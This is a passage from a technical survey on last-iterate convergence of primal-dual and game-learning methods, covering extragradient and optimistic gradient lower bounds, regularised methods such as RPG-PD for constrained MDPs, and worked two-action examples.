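The last iterate does much better when there is no second learner. Suppose a learner minimises a fixed convex function f by gradient steps of size η, with gradients no longer than M. The usual distance argument, applied to the last k + 1 rounds only, bounds the average value of f in those rounds by

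f(x) + (squared distance from the first of these iterates to x)/(2η(k + 1)) + ηM²/2

for any point x. Choosing x to be the first of these iterates makes the middle term vanish. The first value in the block is therefore at most ηM²/2 below the block's average, and removing it cannot raise the average by much. If A_k is the average of the last k values, then

A_k ≤ A_{k+1} + ηM²/(2k).

Repeating this from k = T − 1 down to k = 1 gives

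f(x_T) ≤ A_T + (ηM²/2)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1)).

The sum in brackets is about log T. With η of order 1/√T, the error of the last iterate is at most of order log(T)/√T, compared with 1/√T for the average. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues, 2020) cites Shamir and Zhang (2013) and Jain and colleagues (2019) as showing that decreasing step sizes help the last iterate in non-smooth minimisation.

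This proof compares the learner's recent points with one of its earlier points, which is useful only because f is the same in every round. In a game, the policy learner's objective L(·, λ_t) changes whenever λ does. The argument still shows that the recent policies did about as well against the recent values of λ as an earlier policy would have, but it does not compare the last policy with the earlier one at any single λ. A learner can satisfy the bound while circling, so the large loss comes from having two learners.

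### A slower last iterate for extragradient

Extragradient is a modified gradient method whose last iterate does converge. Each step takes a trial gradient step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from the original point. Golowich and colleagues prove a tight convergence rate of 1/√T for the last iterate. The average iterate converges faster, at 1/T. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 100 steps for the average iterate and 10,000 for the last.

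The upper bound holds for unconstrained convex-concave problems in which the gradient and its derivative both change at a bounded rate. The proof first shows that the squared gradient lengths add up to at most a constant, so at least one of the first T iterates has a gradient of order 1/√T. The bound on how fast the derivative changes then keeps later gradients from growing much larger. Earlier proofs showed that the last iterate converges but gave no rate. The new analysis narrowed the gap between the guarantees for the last iterate and the average, and the lower bound shows that the remaining gap is inherent to this method.

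The lower bound covers methods that apply the same update at every step and use only the current point. An update may include several trial steps or a fixed cycle of step sizes. Decreasing step sizes do not improve the rate for extragradient either. The class has to exclude averaging, since averaging achieves a 1/T rate.

The hard problems are bilinear, and the simplest of them can be written as a CMDP with two nearly identical actions. Let A have reward (1 + ν)/2 and utility (1 − ν)/2, let B have the reverse, and keep the threshold at 1/2. Then

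L = 1/2 + ν(p − 1/2)(1 − λ),

with the same saddle point as before. One extragradient step multiplies the squared distance to it by 1 − η²ν² + η⁴ν⁴. For a fixed ν the distance shrinks geometrically, but it shrinks slowly when ν is small. A small ν also makes a wrong p less costly, since the violation is only νx. The worst case balances these two effects at ν = 1/(η√T). The distance has then fallen to about 61% of its initial value D after T steps, and the error can be as large as 0.6D/(η√T).

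With η = 0.1, ν = 0.1 and T = 10,000, starting from p = 0.9 and λ = 1, the violation falls only from 0.04 to 0.021. Over the same run, the average violation of the trial policies is about −0.0001, by the telescoping identity. The projections onto valid probabilities and non-negative λ are never active, so the theorem's unconstrained setting makes no difference here. The slow convergence is not caused by the small Slater margin, which is only ν/2. Adding a third action with reward 0 and utility 0.9 raises the margin to 0.4, but the method never plays this action as long as λ stays below 1.25. The slow rate of extragradient therefore carries over to CMDPs, even when the margin is large.

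The lower bound uses a different problem for each T. On each fixed problem in this family, extragradient converges geometrically at a rate that depends on ν. The slow uniform rate is compatible with the logarithmic iteration bounds that some CMDP papers prove, because those bounds contain a problem-dependent constant. A user who knew ν could also choose a larger step size, but the theorem concerns methods that are given only the gradient's Lipschitz constant and the initial distance.

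### Anchored methods

The separation does not extend to every gradient method. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, add an anchor to extragradient, which pulls the iterate back towards the starting point z_0 with weight 1/(k + 2) at step k. For one choice of step sizes they prove

‖∇L(z_k)‖² ≤ 27R²‖z_0 − z*‖²/((k + 1)(k + 2)),

where R is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. The gradient of the last iterate is therefore of order 1/k. By convexity, the gap within a bounded region is at most the region's size times the length of the gradient, so the gap also shrinks like 1/k, the rate that plain extragradient achieves only on average. The proof needs no second smoothness assumption. It tracks a quantity that combines the squared gradient with the displacement from the start, and shows that this quantity never increases.

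The lower bound does not apply to the anchored method because its update changes from step to step and always depends on z_0. Anchoring is closely related to averaging. If a method repeatedly applies a fixed linear map and each time pulls the result back toward z_0 with weight 1/(k + 2), its iterate is exactly the average of the points that the map alone would have produced. Extragradient with an anchor does not quite have this form, but the similarity makes its faster rate less surprising.

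### Algorithms that do not forget

Another lower bound applies to optimistic multiplicative weights, the multiplicative update with the latest payoff counted twice. In zero-sum games its average converges at a rate of 1/T that depends only logarithmically on the number of actions, and its last iterate also converges eventually. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that a bound on its last iterate cannot tend to zero if it depends only on T and the numbers of actions. For every small δ they construct a game with two actions per player in which the last iterate's gap is still a constant, independent of δ, after about 1/δ rounds. Optimistic gradient steps achieve a last-iterate rate of 1/√T on all zero-sum games.

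The theorem applies to a broad class of methods that use a constant step size and choose a strategy from the sum of all past payoffs. Cai and colleagues conjecture that changing the step size over time does not help, and an experiment with adaptive step sizes showed the same cycling.

The theorem assumes that both players use the same kind of update, so it doesn't apply as stated to a CMDP when the policy uses multiplicative weights and λ uses gradient steps. The two-action problem still shows the same mechanism if the threshold b is 0.01 instead of 1/2. The best policy is then p = 0.99, with λ* = 1 as before. Starting from p = 1/2 and λ = 0, p soon passes 0.99 and λ begins to rise, but by no more than ηb per round because the violation cannot exceed b. By the time λ reaches 1, the log-odds of A have grown to order 1/b. The policy therefore stays near "always A" long after λ has passed 1,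 and λ climbs almost to 2 before p drops back to 0.99.

By then λ is so high that p keeps falling. In the limit of small steps, where optimistic and ordinary updates follow the same path, p falls to about 0.58 before rising again. The reward at that point is 0.41 below the optimum. With η = 0.1, this takes more than 2,000 rounds. A smaller b delays the drop in proportion to 1/b, while the lost reward stays close to 0.4. The Slater margin is 0.99, so a bound that depends only on the margin and the number of actions could not describe this behavior.

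Projected gradient steps avoid the problem because the projection discards any further push towards A once p reaches 1. As a result, p starts to fall as soon as λ passes 1, and λ overshoots by only about 1.4b. The choice between multiplicative and projected updates can therefore matter more for the last iterate than the standard average bounds suggest, and in those bounds the multiplicative update has the advantage.

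### Games with sampled payoffs

The results so far assume exact gradients. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix games with bandit feedback, in which each player sees only the noisy payoff of the action just played. The players are also uncoupled, meaning they do not communicate or observe each other's actions. In this setting, average strategies converge at a rate of 1/√T. If the strategies actually played must approach equilibrium in every round, the best possible rate is T^(−1/4), measured by the root mean square of the gap. This bound covers every uncoupled algorithm, whereas each earlier bound covered a single family of methods.

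The proof uses the fact that the closer the second player is to its optimal strategy, the less information each round provides. The games have two actions per player. The second player's optimal strategy is an even mixture, which makes both of the first player's actions equally good. The first player's optimal strategy depends on whether an unknown parameter is ε or −ε. If the second player deviates from the even mixture by δ_t in round t, the first player's payoffs in the two cases differ by an amount proportional to δ_tε, and the round provides information proportional to (δ_tε)². Telling the cases apart requires the total information over all rounds to reach a constant.

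If the second player can deviate from equilibrium by a fixed amount, differences of order 1/√T are detectable. But last-iterate convergence forces this deviation, δ_t, to shrink as well. If both players approach equilibrium at a rate f, then T·f²·f² must be of order 1, so f is of order T^(−1/4).

Fiegel and colleagues match this T^(−1/4) rate, up to logarithmic factors, with two algorithms. One runs a standard algorithm in occasional exploration rounds and plays its current average strategy in the rest. The two players share a random number at the start so they explore at the same time. Earlier methods had a proven rate of only T^(−1/8) with high probability. The gap between exponents 1/8 and 1/4 was therefore due to the available methods and proofs, but the gap between 1/4 and 1/2 is unavoidable under these rules.

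The T^(−1/4) lower bound does not apply to CMDPs. It fails if the players observe each other's actions, because they can then estimate every payoff at a rate of 1/√T and play the equilibrium of the estimated game. In a CMDP, one algorithm sets both the policy and λ, so it has the exact value of λ. It also records reward and utility separately, so it can measure how two actions differ in reward or utility even when λ makes them equally good. The weaker 1/√T bound does apply, to both averages and last iterates, because an ordinary bandit problem is a one-step CMDP with a constraint that never binds.

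### Playing the average

If each player simply plays the average of its past strategies, the last strategy played is the average. The difficulty is that the players then receive payoffs for the averages, while the underlying learning algorithm needs payoffs for the strategies it proposed. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, show that linearity solves this problem. If ū_t is the payoff vector that a player observes when the opponent plays the average of t strategies, then tū_t is the sum of the payoff vectors against those t strategies. Subtracting the vectors already recovered leaves the newest one:

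u_t = tū_t − (u_1 + … + u_{t−1}).

The player passes u_t to the learning algorithm, which behaves as it would without the averaging. The players do not need to communicate. With this reduction, the 63rd policy played in the spiral example above would be p = 0.4999 instead of an outlying point. Optimistic multiplicative weights has no uniform last-iterate rate on its own, but the reduction gives it a last iterate with an error of order log(d)/T, where d is the number of actions, making it one of the fastest algorithms available.

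The following rates hold for two-player zero-sum matrix games with exact payoffs. The first two rates for averages omit their dependence on the number of actions.

| Method | Average | Last iterate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 1/√T | Does not converge in general |
| Extragradient, optimistic gradient | 1/T | 1/√T, and no better |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | log(d)/T | Converges, but with no rate common to all games |
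| Anchored versions of extragradient and optimistic gradient | Not needed | 1/T, times a polynomial in d |
| Extragradient with fixed entropy regularisation | Not needed | log(d)·log(T)/T, at a final step chosen in advance |
| Averaging reduction with optimistic multiplicative weights | Not needed | log(d)/T |

Restricting the guarantee to a final step chosen in advance is a weakness. Cai and colleagues point out that any algorithm whose average iterate performs well can meet such a guarantee trivially, by running for T − 1 steps and playing the average at step T. They therefore require a bound that holds at every step. Regularisation that decreases over time provides one, but at the slower rate of T^(−1/4).

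The same objection applies to CMDP theorems that set the regularisation from a target accuracy ε, at least when the user can compute the average. The reduction needs payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy, but values in problems with more than one step are generally not linear in the policy. They are linear in occupancy measures, so when it is practical to average these after every round, a good last policy is no harder to obtain than a good average. The last-iterate problem is therefore serious mainly for methods that must update a policy directly, such as those that train a neural network.

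### From games to CMDPs

A single hard instance, even a one-step CMDP, can establish a lower bound, whereas an upper bound must hold for every CMDP, including those with long horizons. Ding and colleagues identify three obstacles to reusing convergence proofs from games.

One obstacle is that the value is not concave in the policy. The performance-difference lemma handles this, as it does in proofs about averages, but the proof must then show that a distance shrinks when each state is weighted by how often π* visits it.

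Another difficulty is that no single policy in a CMDP is optimal from every state. Some proofs for Markov games, in which two players act in each state, work backwards from later states. Once the values of those states are nearly correct, the current state is a small matrix game that the players can solve separately. A CMDP does not split into one small game per state, because the right action in one state depends on how much utility the policy collects elsewhere.

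The players also affect the game differently. The policy determines which states the agent visits, while λ is a single number shared by all states that affects only the payoffs. Changing λ therefore shifts the learning target in every state at once.

All three obstacles disappear if the algorithm works with occupancy measures, because the Lagrangian is then bilinear. Ding and colleagues note that existing last-iterate results for bilinear games then apply almost directly, and they use these results to obtain a method that converges geometrically. They consider this route indirect and focus on methods that update the policy itself.

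Some general lower bounds also do not apply to CMDPs with only a few constraints. Golowich and colleagues note that the classical proofs of a 1/T limit for all first-order methods require more dimensions than steps, but λ has only a few dimensions in these CMDPs.

For policy-based methods in CMDPs, much of the apparent difficulty of a last-iterate guarantee therefore falls under the third sense of "harder". The bound for Ding and colleagues' regularised method is ε^-6, compared with about ε^-1 for the average of PMD-PD. Some methods, such as extragradient, need ε^-2 for a uniform last-iterate guarantee, and multiplicative updates without regularisation may have no such guarantee. None of these lower bounds implies an exponent of 6.

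## Convergence proofs with exact values: regularised primal-dual methods

Two small extra terms in the Lagrangian of the two-action problem turn the outward spiral of the gradient method into an inward one. With a weight τ > 0, the regularised Lagrangian is

L_τ = 1/2 + (p − 1/2)(1 − λ) − (τ/2)(p − 1/2)² + (τ/2)λ².

It is strictly concave in p and strictly convex in λ, so it has exactly one saddle point. Let x_t and y_t now stand for the deviations of p_t and λ_t from that point. A simultaneous gradient step gives

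x_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)x_t − ηy_t and y_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)y_t + ηx_t.

Each step of the regularised method multiplies the squared distance to the saddle point by (1 − ητ)² + η², compared with 1 + η² for the unregularised method. With τ = η = 0.1, the regularised factor is 0.9901, so each step multiplies the distance by about 0.995.

The saddle point has moved, however. Setting both derivatives of L_τ to zero gives 1 − λ = τ(p − 1/2) and p − 1/2 = τλ, with the solution

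p − 1/2 = τ/(1 + τ²) and λ = 1/(1 + τ²).

For τ = 0.1, the method converges to p = 0.599 and λ = 0.990, and the limiting policy misses the utility threshold by 0.099. The λ² term causes this violation because it pulls λ towards zero at every step, so λ can stay constant only if the policy violates the constraint by τλ.

A larger τ gives faster convergence, but to a worse policy. For each τ, the table uses the step size τ/(1 + τ²), which shrinks the distance fastest.

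| τ | Limiting p | Violation in the limit | Steps to reduce the distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.099 | 463 |
| 0.01 | 0.510 | 0.010 | about 46,000 |

The step size η must also stay below 2τ/(1 + τ²), or the distance grows again. For example, if τ is lowered from 0.1 to 0.01 to reduce the bias and η stays at 0.1, the iterates spiral outward again. Reaching an error of ε in this problem requires τ and η of order ε, and therefore on the order of ε^-2 steps, up to a logarithmic factor.

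### The RPG-PD method

In their 2023 paper on last iterates, Ding and colleagues carry this idea over to CMDPs with a method called regularised policy gradient primal-dual, or RPG-PD. Its Lagrangian is

L_τ(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ(V_u(π) − b) + τ(h(π) + λ²/2), with h(π) = E( −Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) ).

The term h(π) is the expected discounted entropy of the policy, which ranges from 0 for a deterministic policy to log|A|/(1 − γ) for the uniform policy. Entropy serves the same purpose as the quadratic policy term above and suits multiplicative updates better. In the two-action problem with τ = 0.1, it puts the saddle point at p = 0.596, almost the same place as before.

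Ding and colleagues show that L_τ is concave in the occupancy measure, although it is not concave in the policy. It therefore has a saddle point (π*_τ, λ*_τ), and the strict version of the same argument proves that the saddle point is unique.

Each step of RPG-PD updates the policy and λ once, with the same step size η. Let Q_t(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then following π_t, under the combined signal r + λ_t u − τ log π_t. In its simplest form the method is

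π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp(ηQ_t(s, a)),

λ_{t+1} = the point of [0, λ_max] nearest to (1 − ητ)λ_t + ηv_t,

where v_t is the constraint violation as before and λ_max = 1/((1 − γ)ξ) is the Slater bound.

The only differences from the unregularised natural policy gradient method are the factor 1 − ητ on λ and the logarithm in the signal, which affects the policy similarly. The logarithm's current-action term multiplies the new probability by π_t(a|s)^(−ητ), so the update in effect starts from π_t(a|s)^(1 − ητ), and the influence of old payoffs decays geometrically. In the two-action problem, the log-odds of action A can never exceed 1/τ in a run that starts from the uniform policy, whereas the unregularised multiplicative update has no such limit.

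Ding and colleagues' proof needs a fixed bound on Q_t, but the logarithm of a very small probability is very large in magnitude. They therefore project each updated policy onto the set of policies whose action probabilities are all at least ε_0/|A|, for a small ε_0. Müller and colleagues object that this projection requires solving a convex problem at every iteration, and they prove convergence without it, using the closed-form update above. Their analysis weights the square of Q_t(s, a) by the action's probability. An action with probability q then contributes about τ²q(log q)², and q(log q)² never exceeds 0.55, however small q becomes.

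### Why the distance shrinks

The proof follows a single number, the potential

Φ_t = K_t + (λ_t − λ*_τ)²/2, with K_t = Σ_s d*(s) KL(π*_τ(·|s), π_t(·|s)).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and d*(s) is the discounted frequency with which the regularised optimal policy π*_τ visits state s.

For the policy half, take logarithms in the multiplicative update. In each state the divergence from π*_τ changes by

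−η Σ_a (π*_τ(a|s) − π_t(a|s)) Q_t(s, a),

plus an error of order η². Weighted by d*(s) and summed over states, the performance-difference lemma turns this into −η times the difference in value between π*_τ and π_t under the combined signal.

The regularisation enters at this point. The signal contains −τ log π_t, and its value under π*_τ is not τh(π*_τ) but τh(π*_τ) + τK_t, because π*_τ chooses the actions while π_t supplies the logarithm. The surplus τK_t is what produces the contraction:

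K_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ)K_t − η[L_τ(π*_τ, λ_t) − L_τ(π_t, λ_t)] + an error of order η².

For the dual half, L_τ is a parabola in λ with curvature τ. The usual projection argument then gives

(λ_{t+1} − λ*_τ)²/2 ≤ (1 − ητ)(λ_t − λ*_τ)²/2 − η[L_τ(π_t, λ_t) − L_τ(π_t, λ*_τ)] + an error of order η².

Adding the two inequalities cancels L_τ(π_t, λ_t). The brackets that remain combine to L_τ(π*_τ, λ_t) − L_τ(π_t, λ*_τ), which the definition of a saddle point makes non-negative, so the proof can drop it. What is left is

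Φ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ)Φ_t + Cη².

Without regularisation, the proof had only that non-negative difference to set against the error terms. Here the factor 1 − ητ does the work.

Applying the inequality t times and summing the geometric series of errors gives

Φ_t ≤ (1 − ητ)^t Φ_0 + Cη/τ.

The theorem of Ding and colleagues has this form with explicit constants. C depends on the horizon 1/(1 − γ) and the Slater margin, and logarithmically on the number of actions and ε_0. The number of states does not appear in C, and it does not enter through Φ_0 either, because K_0 is at most log|A|/(1 − γ) when the initial policy is uniform.

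The leftover term Cη/τ is partly an artefact of the proof, which adds the same error Cη² at every step, including steps close to the saddle point, where the true change is nearly zero. Both updates leave (π*_τ, λ*_τ) unchanged as long as the projections do not interfere. In the two-action problem, the gradient method has no leftover term and converges for η up to about 2τ. The bound for RPG-PD is useful only when η is far smaller than τ.

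### From distance to value, and the exponent 6

A small Φ_t means that π_t resembles π*_τ in the states that matter to π*_τ. To turn this into a statement about reward, apply the performance-difference lemma once more, again with the weights d*. In each state, Pinsker's inequality bounds the total difference between the two action distributions by the square root of twice their divergence. Averaging over states, whose weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), gives

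|V_r(π*_τ) − V_r(π_t)| ≤ √(2Φ_t)/(1 − γ)^(3/2),

and the same bound for V_u. Müller and colleagues and Tran and colleagues use this inequality for episodes of H steps, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ).

The square root is expensive. A value error of order ε requires Φ_t of order ε², so both parts of the bound on Φ_t must be that small. For the leftover term this means η of order ε²τ. The geometric term then needs on the order of

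1/(ητ) = 1/(ε²τ²)

steps, times a logarithm. The choice of τ therefore fixes the exponent. Ding and colleagues take τ of order ε² and η of order ε⁴. Then η/τ is of order ε², as required, and 1/(ητ) is of order ε^-6.

In practice the bound is far from tight. In the two-action problem, splitting a target accuracy of 0.1 equally between the bias and the remaining distance gives τ = 0.05. The theorem's constants then give a bound of tens of millions of steps from a uniform policy and λ = 0. The regularised gradient method from the start of this section, with τ = η = 0.05, needs about 2,400 steps from the same starting point.

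The guarantee holds for every later step, but η and τ are fixed for the whole run, so running longer does not remove the bias.

### Returning to the original problem

So far we have compared π_t with π*_τ, but the goal is to solve the original CMDP. How large τ can be depends on how far π*_τ is from solving it.

The reward side is easy. The saddle-point property allows a comparison with the original optimum π* on one side and with λ = 0 on the other:

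V_r(π*) ≤ L_τ(π*, λ*_τ) ≤ L_τ(π*_τ, 0) = V_r(π*_τ) + τh(π*_τ).

Regularisation therefore lowers reward by at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ). The loss tends to be much smaller when one action is clearly better than the rest. Suppose a one-step problem has two actions, no active constraint and τ = 0.1. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the regularised policy picks the worse action about once in 22,000 tries. If the rewards differ by only 0.1, it does so 27% of the time and loses 0.027 in expected reward.

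The constraint is harder to handle, and the published analyses disagree on how easily results for one constraint extend to several. Ding and colleagues treat a single constraint and say that both their theory and their algorithm extend readily. Müller and colleagues consider the extension non-trivial because the earlier conversion relies on there being only one constraint and because, in their view, the textbook argument for approximate saddle points does not carry over to regularised ones.

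Their solution is to enlarge the interval for λ. A short calculation shows why this helps. By the saddle-point property, V_r(π*) ≤ L_τ(π*_τ, λ) for every permitted λ. Put the maximum weight λ_max on one constraint, which π*_τ violates by v, and zero on all the others. Rearranging and dividing by λ_max gives

v ≤ (V_r(π*_τ) − V_r(π*) + τh(π*_τ))/λ_max + τλ_max/2.

As λ_max grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Müller and colleagues prove a bound with the same two kinds of term. For both terms to be of order ε, λ_max must be of order 1/ε and τ of order ε². This argument can therefore guarantee a bias of at most order √τ.

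The larger interval also slows the contraction. The combined signal r + λu can now be as large as 1/ε, and the constant C in the leftover term grows with its square. To keep the leftover term at ε², η must shrink to order ε⁶. With these settings, 1/(ητ) is of order ε^-8. Müller and colleagues use exactly these settings in their theorem but state a bound of ε^-10, which seems looser than their contraction inequality requires.

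Tran and colleagues avoid the growing interval by looking at the slope of L_τ in λ. For each constraint i, the derivative of L_τ(π*_τ, λ) with respect to λ_i is τλ_i minus the violation v_i of π*_τ. Since λ*_τ minimises this function over the interval, there are three possibilities for each component:

- If λ*_τ,i lies strictly inside the interval, the derivative is zero and the violation equals τλ*_τ,i exactly.
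- If λ*_τ,i = 0, the policy satisfies the constraint.
- If λ*_τ,i sits at the upper end, the violation is at least τλ_max, and the derivative gives no upper limit on it.

A slightly wider interval rules out the last case. Inserting the Slater policy into the saddle-point inequality, as in the unregularised problem, shows that no component of λ*_τ exceeds H(1 + τ log|A|)/ξ. Tran and colleagues set λ_max = 2H(1 + log|A|)/ξ, which is at least twice this bound when τ ≤ 1, so no component can reach the upper end of the interval. The policy π*_τ then violates each constraint by τ times its multiplier, which is at most τH(1 + τ log|A|)/ξ for any number of constraints. In the two-action problem, the violation is 0.1 × 0.990 = 0.099.

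The bias is now of order τ, with a λ_max that does not depend on ε, so τ can be of order ε. The formula 1/(ε²τ²) then gives ε^-4. Tran and colleagues state their rates for sampled data, but their theorem includes the exact case. If the evaluation and policy-fitting errors are zero, only the contraction and its leftover term remain, and τ of order ε with η of order ε³ is enough.

| Analysis | λ_max | τ | η | Steps implied by 1/(ητ) |
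|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Fixed | ε² | ε⁴ | ε^-6 |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε | ε² | ε⁶ | ε^-8 (theorem states ε^-10) |
| Tran and colleagues, with exact values | Fixed | ε | ε³ | ε^-4 |

All three analyses concern nearly the same algorithm. They differ in the conversion and the settings it allows, so the exponents 6 and 10 reflect the proofs more than how fast regularised methods converge. Tran and colleagues also attribute their improved episode counts mainly to the sharper conversion.

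The violation equals τλ*_τ exactly, so no conversion can allow a τ much larger than ε as long as both terms have the same weight and the constraint is binding. Lu and colleagues give the entropy and λ² terms separate weights and find that the entropy weight controls the bias in reward and the λ² weight controls the bias in the constraint. They also prove bounds of order ε^-5 and ε^-3.5 for single-loop methods with the same two terms, using an analysis that starts from dual descent.

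### Whether the theorem needs coverage

The coverage assumption requires the initial distribution ρ to give every state positive probability. It fails for a robot that always starts from its charging station. Sources disagree about whether RPG-PD needs this assumption.

Lu and colleagues' comparison of last-iterate guarantees marks the ε^-6 result for RPG-PD as dependent on coverage, but Ding and colleagues write that the method does not need an exploratory initial distribution. Their theorem and the corollary with the ε^-6 rate list only the Slater condition. For the optimistic-gradient method in the same paper, they do assume that every state has positive initial probability. The same comparison by Lu and colleagues marks the extension of RPG-PD to policies with features as free of the coverage assumption, which would be odd if the simpler case needed it.

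The argument above supports Ding and colleagues, because it uses the weights d* throughout, both in the contraction and in the conversion to values. Coverage is usually needed when a proof replaces one set of state weights with another, such as the current policy's visits with the optimal policy's. The ratio of the two can be infinite if some state has no initial probability, but no such ratio appears here. Müller and colleagues use the same potential for episodes that all start from one fixed state, and Lu and colleagues list that result as not requiring coverage.

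States that no policy can reach from ρ matter only for uniqueness. The actions chosen in such a state do not affect L_τ, so the regularised optimal policy is not unique there. This is harmless, because the state has weight zero in Φ_t and the contraction holds for any saddle point. The entry in Lu and colleagues' comparison therefore looks like a mistake.

Exact values make this independence from ρ easier to achieve. The update uses Q_t(s, a) in every state, including states that π_t almost never visits. A known model provides these values without exploration. A learner that has to estimate them from its own trajectories must either explore or assume that the starting distribution covers those states.

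### A final policy with no violation

Training against a tightened threshold, b + δ instead of b, removes the remaining violation. Ding and colleagues show that, for small enough ε, there is a fixed δ for which RPG-PD's last policy has a reward gap of at most ε and no violation.

The price in reward has a simple range. Every policy satisfies g + λ*v ≥ 0, where g is its reward gap and v its violation. A policy whose utility is at least b + δ has v ≤ −δ, so it gives up at least λ*δ in reward. In the other direction, mix the occupancy measures of π* and the Slater policy π̄, with weight δ/ξ on π̄. The mixture has utility of at least b + δ, and it loses

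(δ/ξ)(V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)) ≤ δ/((1 − γ)ξ).

The best policy for the tightened problem therefore loses between λ*δ and δ/((1 − γ)ξ) in value. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, tightening by 0.01 reduces the value by at most 0.1, on a scale where values go up to 10. Since δ is of order ε, the reward gap stays of order ε and the exponent does not change.

The margin δ has to be smaller than ξ, or the tightened problem may have no solution. Even then, the tightened problem has a Slater margin of only ξ − δ, so the bound on λ* grows as δ approaches ξ. If a constraint is barely feasible, the method works only with a very small δ, which requires a very accurate run.

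For a regularised method the two biases can partly cancel. In the two-action problem with τ = 0.1, the saddle point for the threshold 1/2 + δ is at

p − 1/2 = (τ − δ)/(1 + τ²).

Tightening by δ = 0.1 moves the limit from p = 0.599 to exactly p = 1/2, which is feasible and optimal. It removes only the reward that the regularised policy had gained by violating the constraint. The right δ is τλ*, but the user does not normally know λ*. A user who relied on the general bound λ* ≤ 1/ξ = 2 would tighten by 0.2, which would move the limit to p = 0.401. This is safe but loses 0.099 in reward. With exact values, the user can avoid most of this loss by computing V_u for the final policy, adjusting δ and running the method again.

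## Convergence proofs with exact values: optimistic gradient methods

An optimistic gradient step uses a guess at the next gradient in place of the current one. If the gradient changes by the same amount as in the last step, the next gradient will be twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the two-action problem, with x = p − 1/2 and y = λ − 1, the method is

x_{t+1} = x_t − η(2y_t − y_{t−1}) and y_{t+1} = y_t + η(2x_t − x_{t−1}).

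The name has nothing to do with optimism in exploration, where a learner deliberately overrates actions it has rarely tried.

The update for p is a plain gradient step plus a correction, −η(y_t − y_{t−1}). Since λ changes by about ηx_t per step, the correction is about −η²x_t, which pulls p towards 1/2. The corresponding correction for λ pulls it towards 1. Regularisation with τ = η damps the spiral equally strongly but shifts the limit. The optimistic correction depends only on how the gradient has changed, so it vanishes once the iterates settle.

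### The two-action problem without bias

Treating the pair as a complex number z = x + iy turns the two updates into one:

z_{t+1} = z_t + iη(2z_t − z_{t−1}).

Trying z_t = m^t gives m² − (1 + 2iη)m + iη = 0. For η up to 1/2, the roots satisfy

m = (1 ± √(1 − 4η²))/2 + iη and |m|² = (1 ± √(1 − 4η²))/2.

With η = 0.1, the root with the minus sign has length 0.10, so its contribution dies out within a few steps. The other root has |m|² = 0.9899, so the distance to the saddle point is then multiplied by 0.995 at each step and falls tenfold every 454 steps. The iterates converge to exactly p = 1/2 and λ = 1.

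From p = 0.6 and λ = 1, the optimistic method reaches p = 0.573 after 63 steps, about one circuit, while plain gradient steps reach 0.637. After about 910 steps, the pair is within 0.001 of the saddle point. The regularised method with τ = 0.1 converges at almost the same speed, but to p = 0.599. The optimistic method converges faster with larger steps, up to η = 1/2, where |m| is 0.71. The iterates diverge when η is above 1/√3, or about 0.58.

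### Approximating the proximal-point method

Mokhtari and colleagues explain the optimistic gradient and extragradient methods as approximations of the proximal-point method, which uses the gradient at the new point:

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηy_{t+1} and y_{t+1} = y_t + ηx_{t+1}.

A proximal-point step run backwards is an ordinary gradient step from the new point to the old one. Ordinary steps in this problem multiply the squared distance to the solution by 1 + η², so proximal-point steps divide it by 1 + η². The method therefore converges for any step size, but the new point appears on both sides of the equations, so each step requires solving another saddle-point problem.

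Extragradient estimates the new gradient with a trial step, and the optimistic method estimates it by extrapolation. All three methods multiply the squared distance by about 1 − η² when η is small.

| Method | Factor on the squared distance | Value at η = 0.1 | New gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 + η² | 1.0100 | 1 |
| Proximal point | 1/(1 + η²) | 0.9901 | Solves an equation |
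| Extragradient | 1 − η² + η⁴ | 0.9901 | 2 |
| Optimistic gradient | (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2 | 0.9899 | 1 |

In a CMDP, each new gradient requires an exact policy evaluation, so an optimistic step needs half as many evaluations as an extragradient step.

### Linear rates in constrained games

The calculation above ignores the limits on p and λ. These limits usually matter in a CMDP because an optimal policy gives many actions probability zero. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) credits Liang and Stokes (2019) with a proof that optimistic steps converge exponentially fast in bilinear problems without such limits, if the payoff matrix is square and has full rank. Optimisation researchers call this a linear rate because the logarithm of the error falls linearly with the number of steps.

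Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, prove a linear rate when the limits are linear inequalities. Let z combine both learners' variables, let −F(z) be the direction in which each learner improves, and let P be the projection onto the allowed set. The method keeps two points:

z_t = P(ẑ_t − ηF(z_{t−1})) and ẑ_{t+1} = P(ẑ_t − ηF(z_t)).

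When the projection has no effect, eliminating ẑ gives back the step along 2F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1}).

The proof begins by showing that movement produces progress. Let Θ_t be the squared distance from ẑ_t to the nearest solution, plus a small correction, and let ζ_t = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_t‖² + ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖² measure how far the method moves in round t. Then

Θ_{t+1} ≤ Θ_t − (15/16)ζ_t.

Proofs about averages normally discard the terms that measure how far the iterates move. Here all the progress comes from these terms, so the proof must still rule out that the method barely moves while far from a solution.

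An error bound rules this out. For some constant C > 0 and every allowed z, it requires that

max over allowed z' of F(z)·(z − z')/‖z − z'‖ ≥ C × (distance from z to the solution set).

The left side is the steepest slope in any allowed direction. Inside the set it is simply the length of the gradient, so the gradient must grow at least in proportion to the distance. The movement ζ_t is then at least a multiple of η²C² times the squared distance, and Wei and colleagues obtain

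squared distance of z_t ≤ 64 × (squared distance of ẑ_1) × (1 + K)^(−t), with K = min(16η²C²/81, 1/2),

for step sizes up to 1/(8L), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient.

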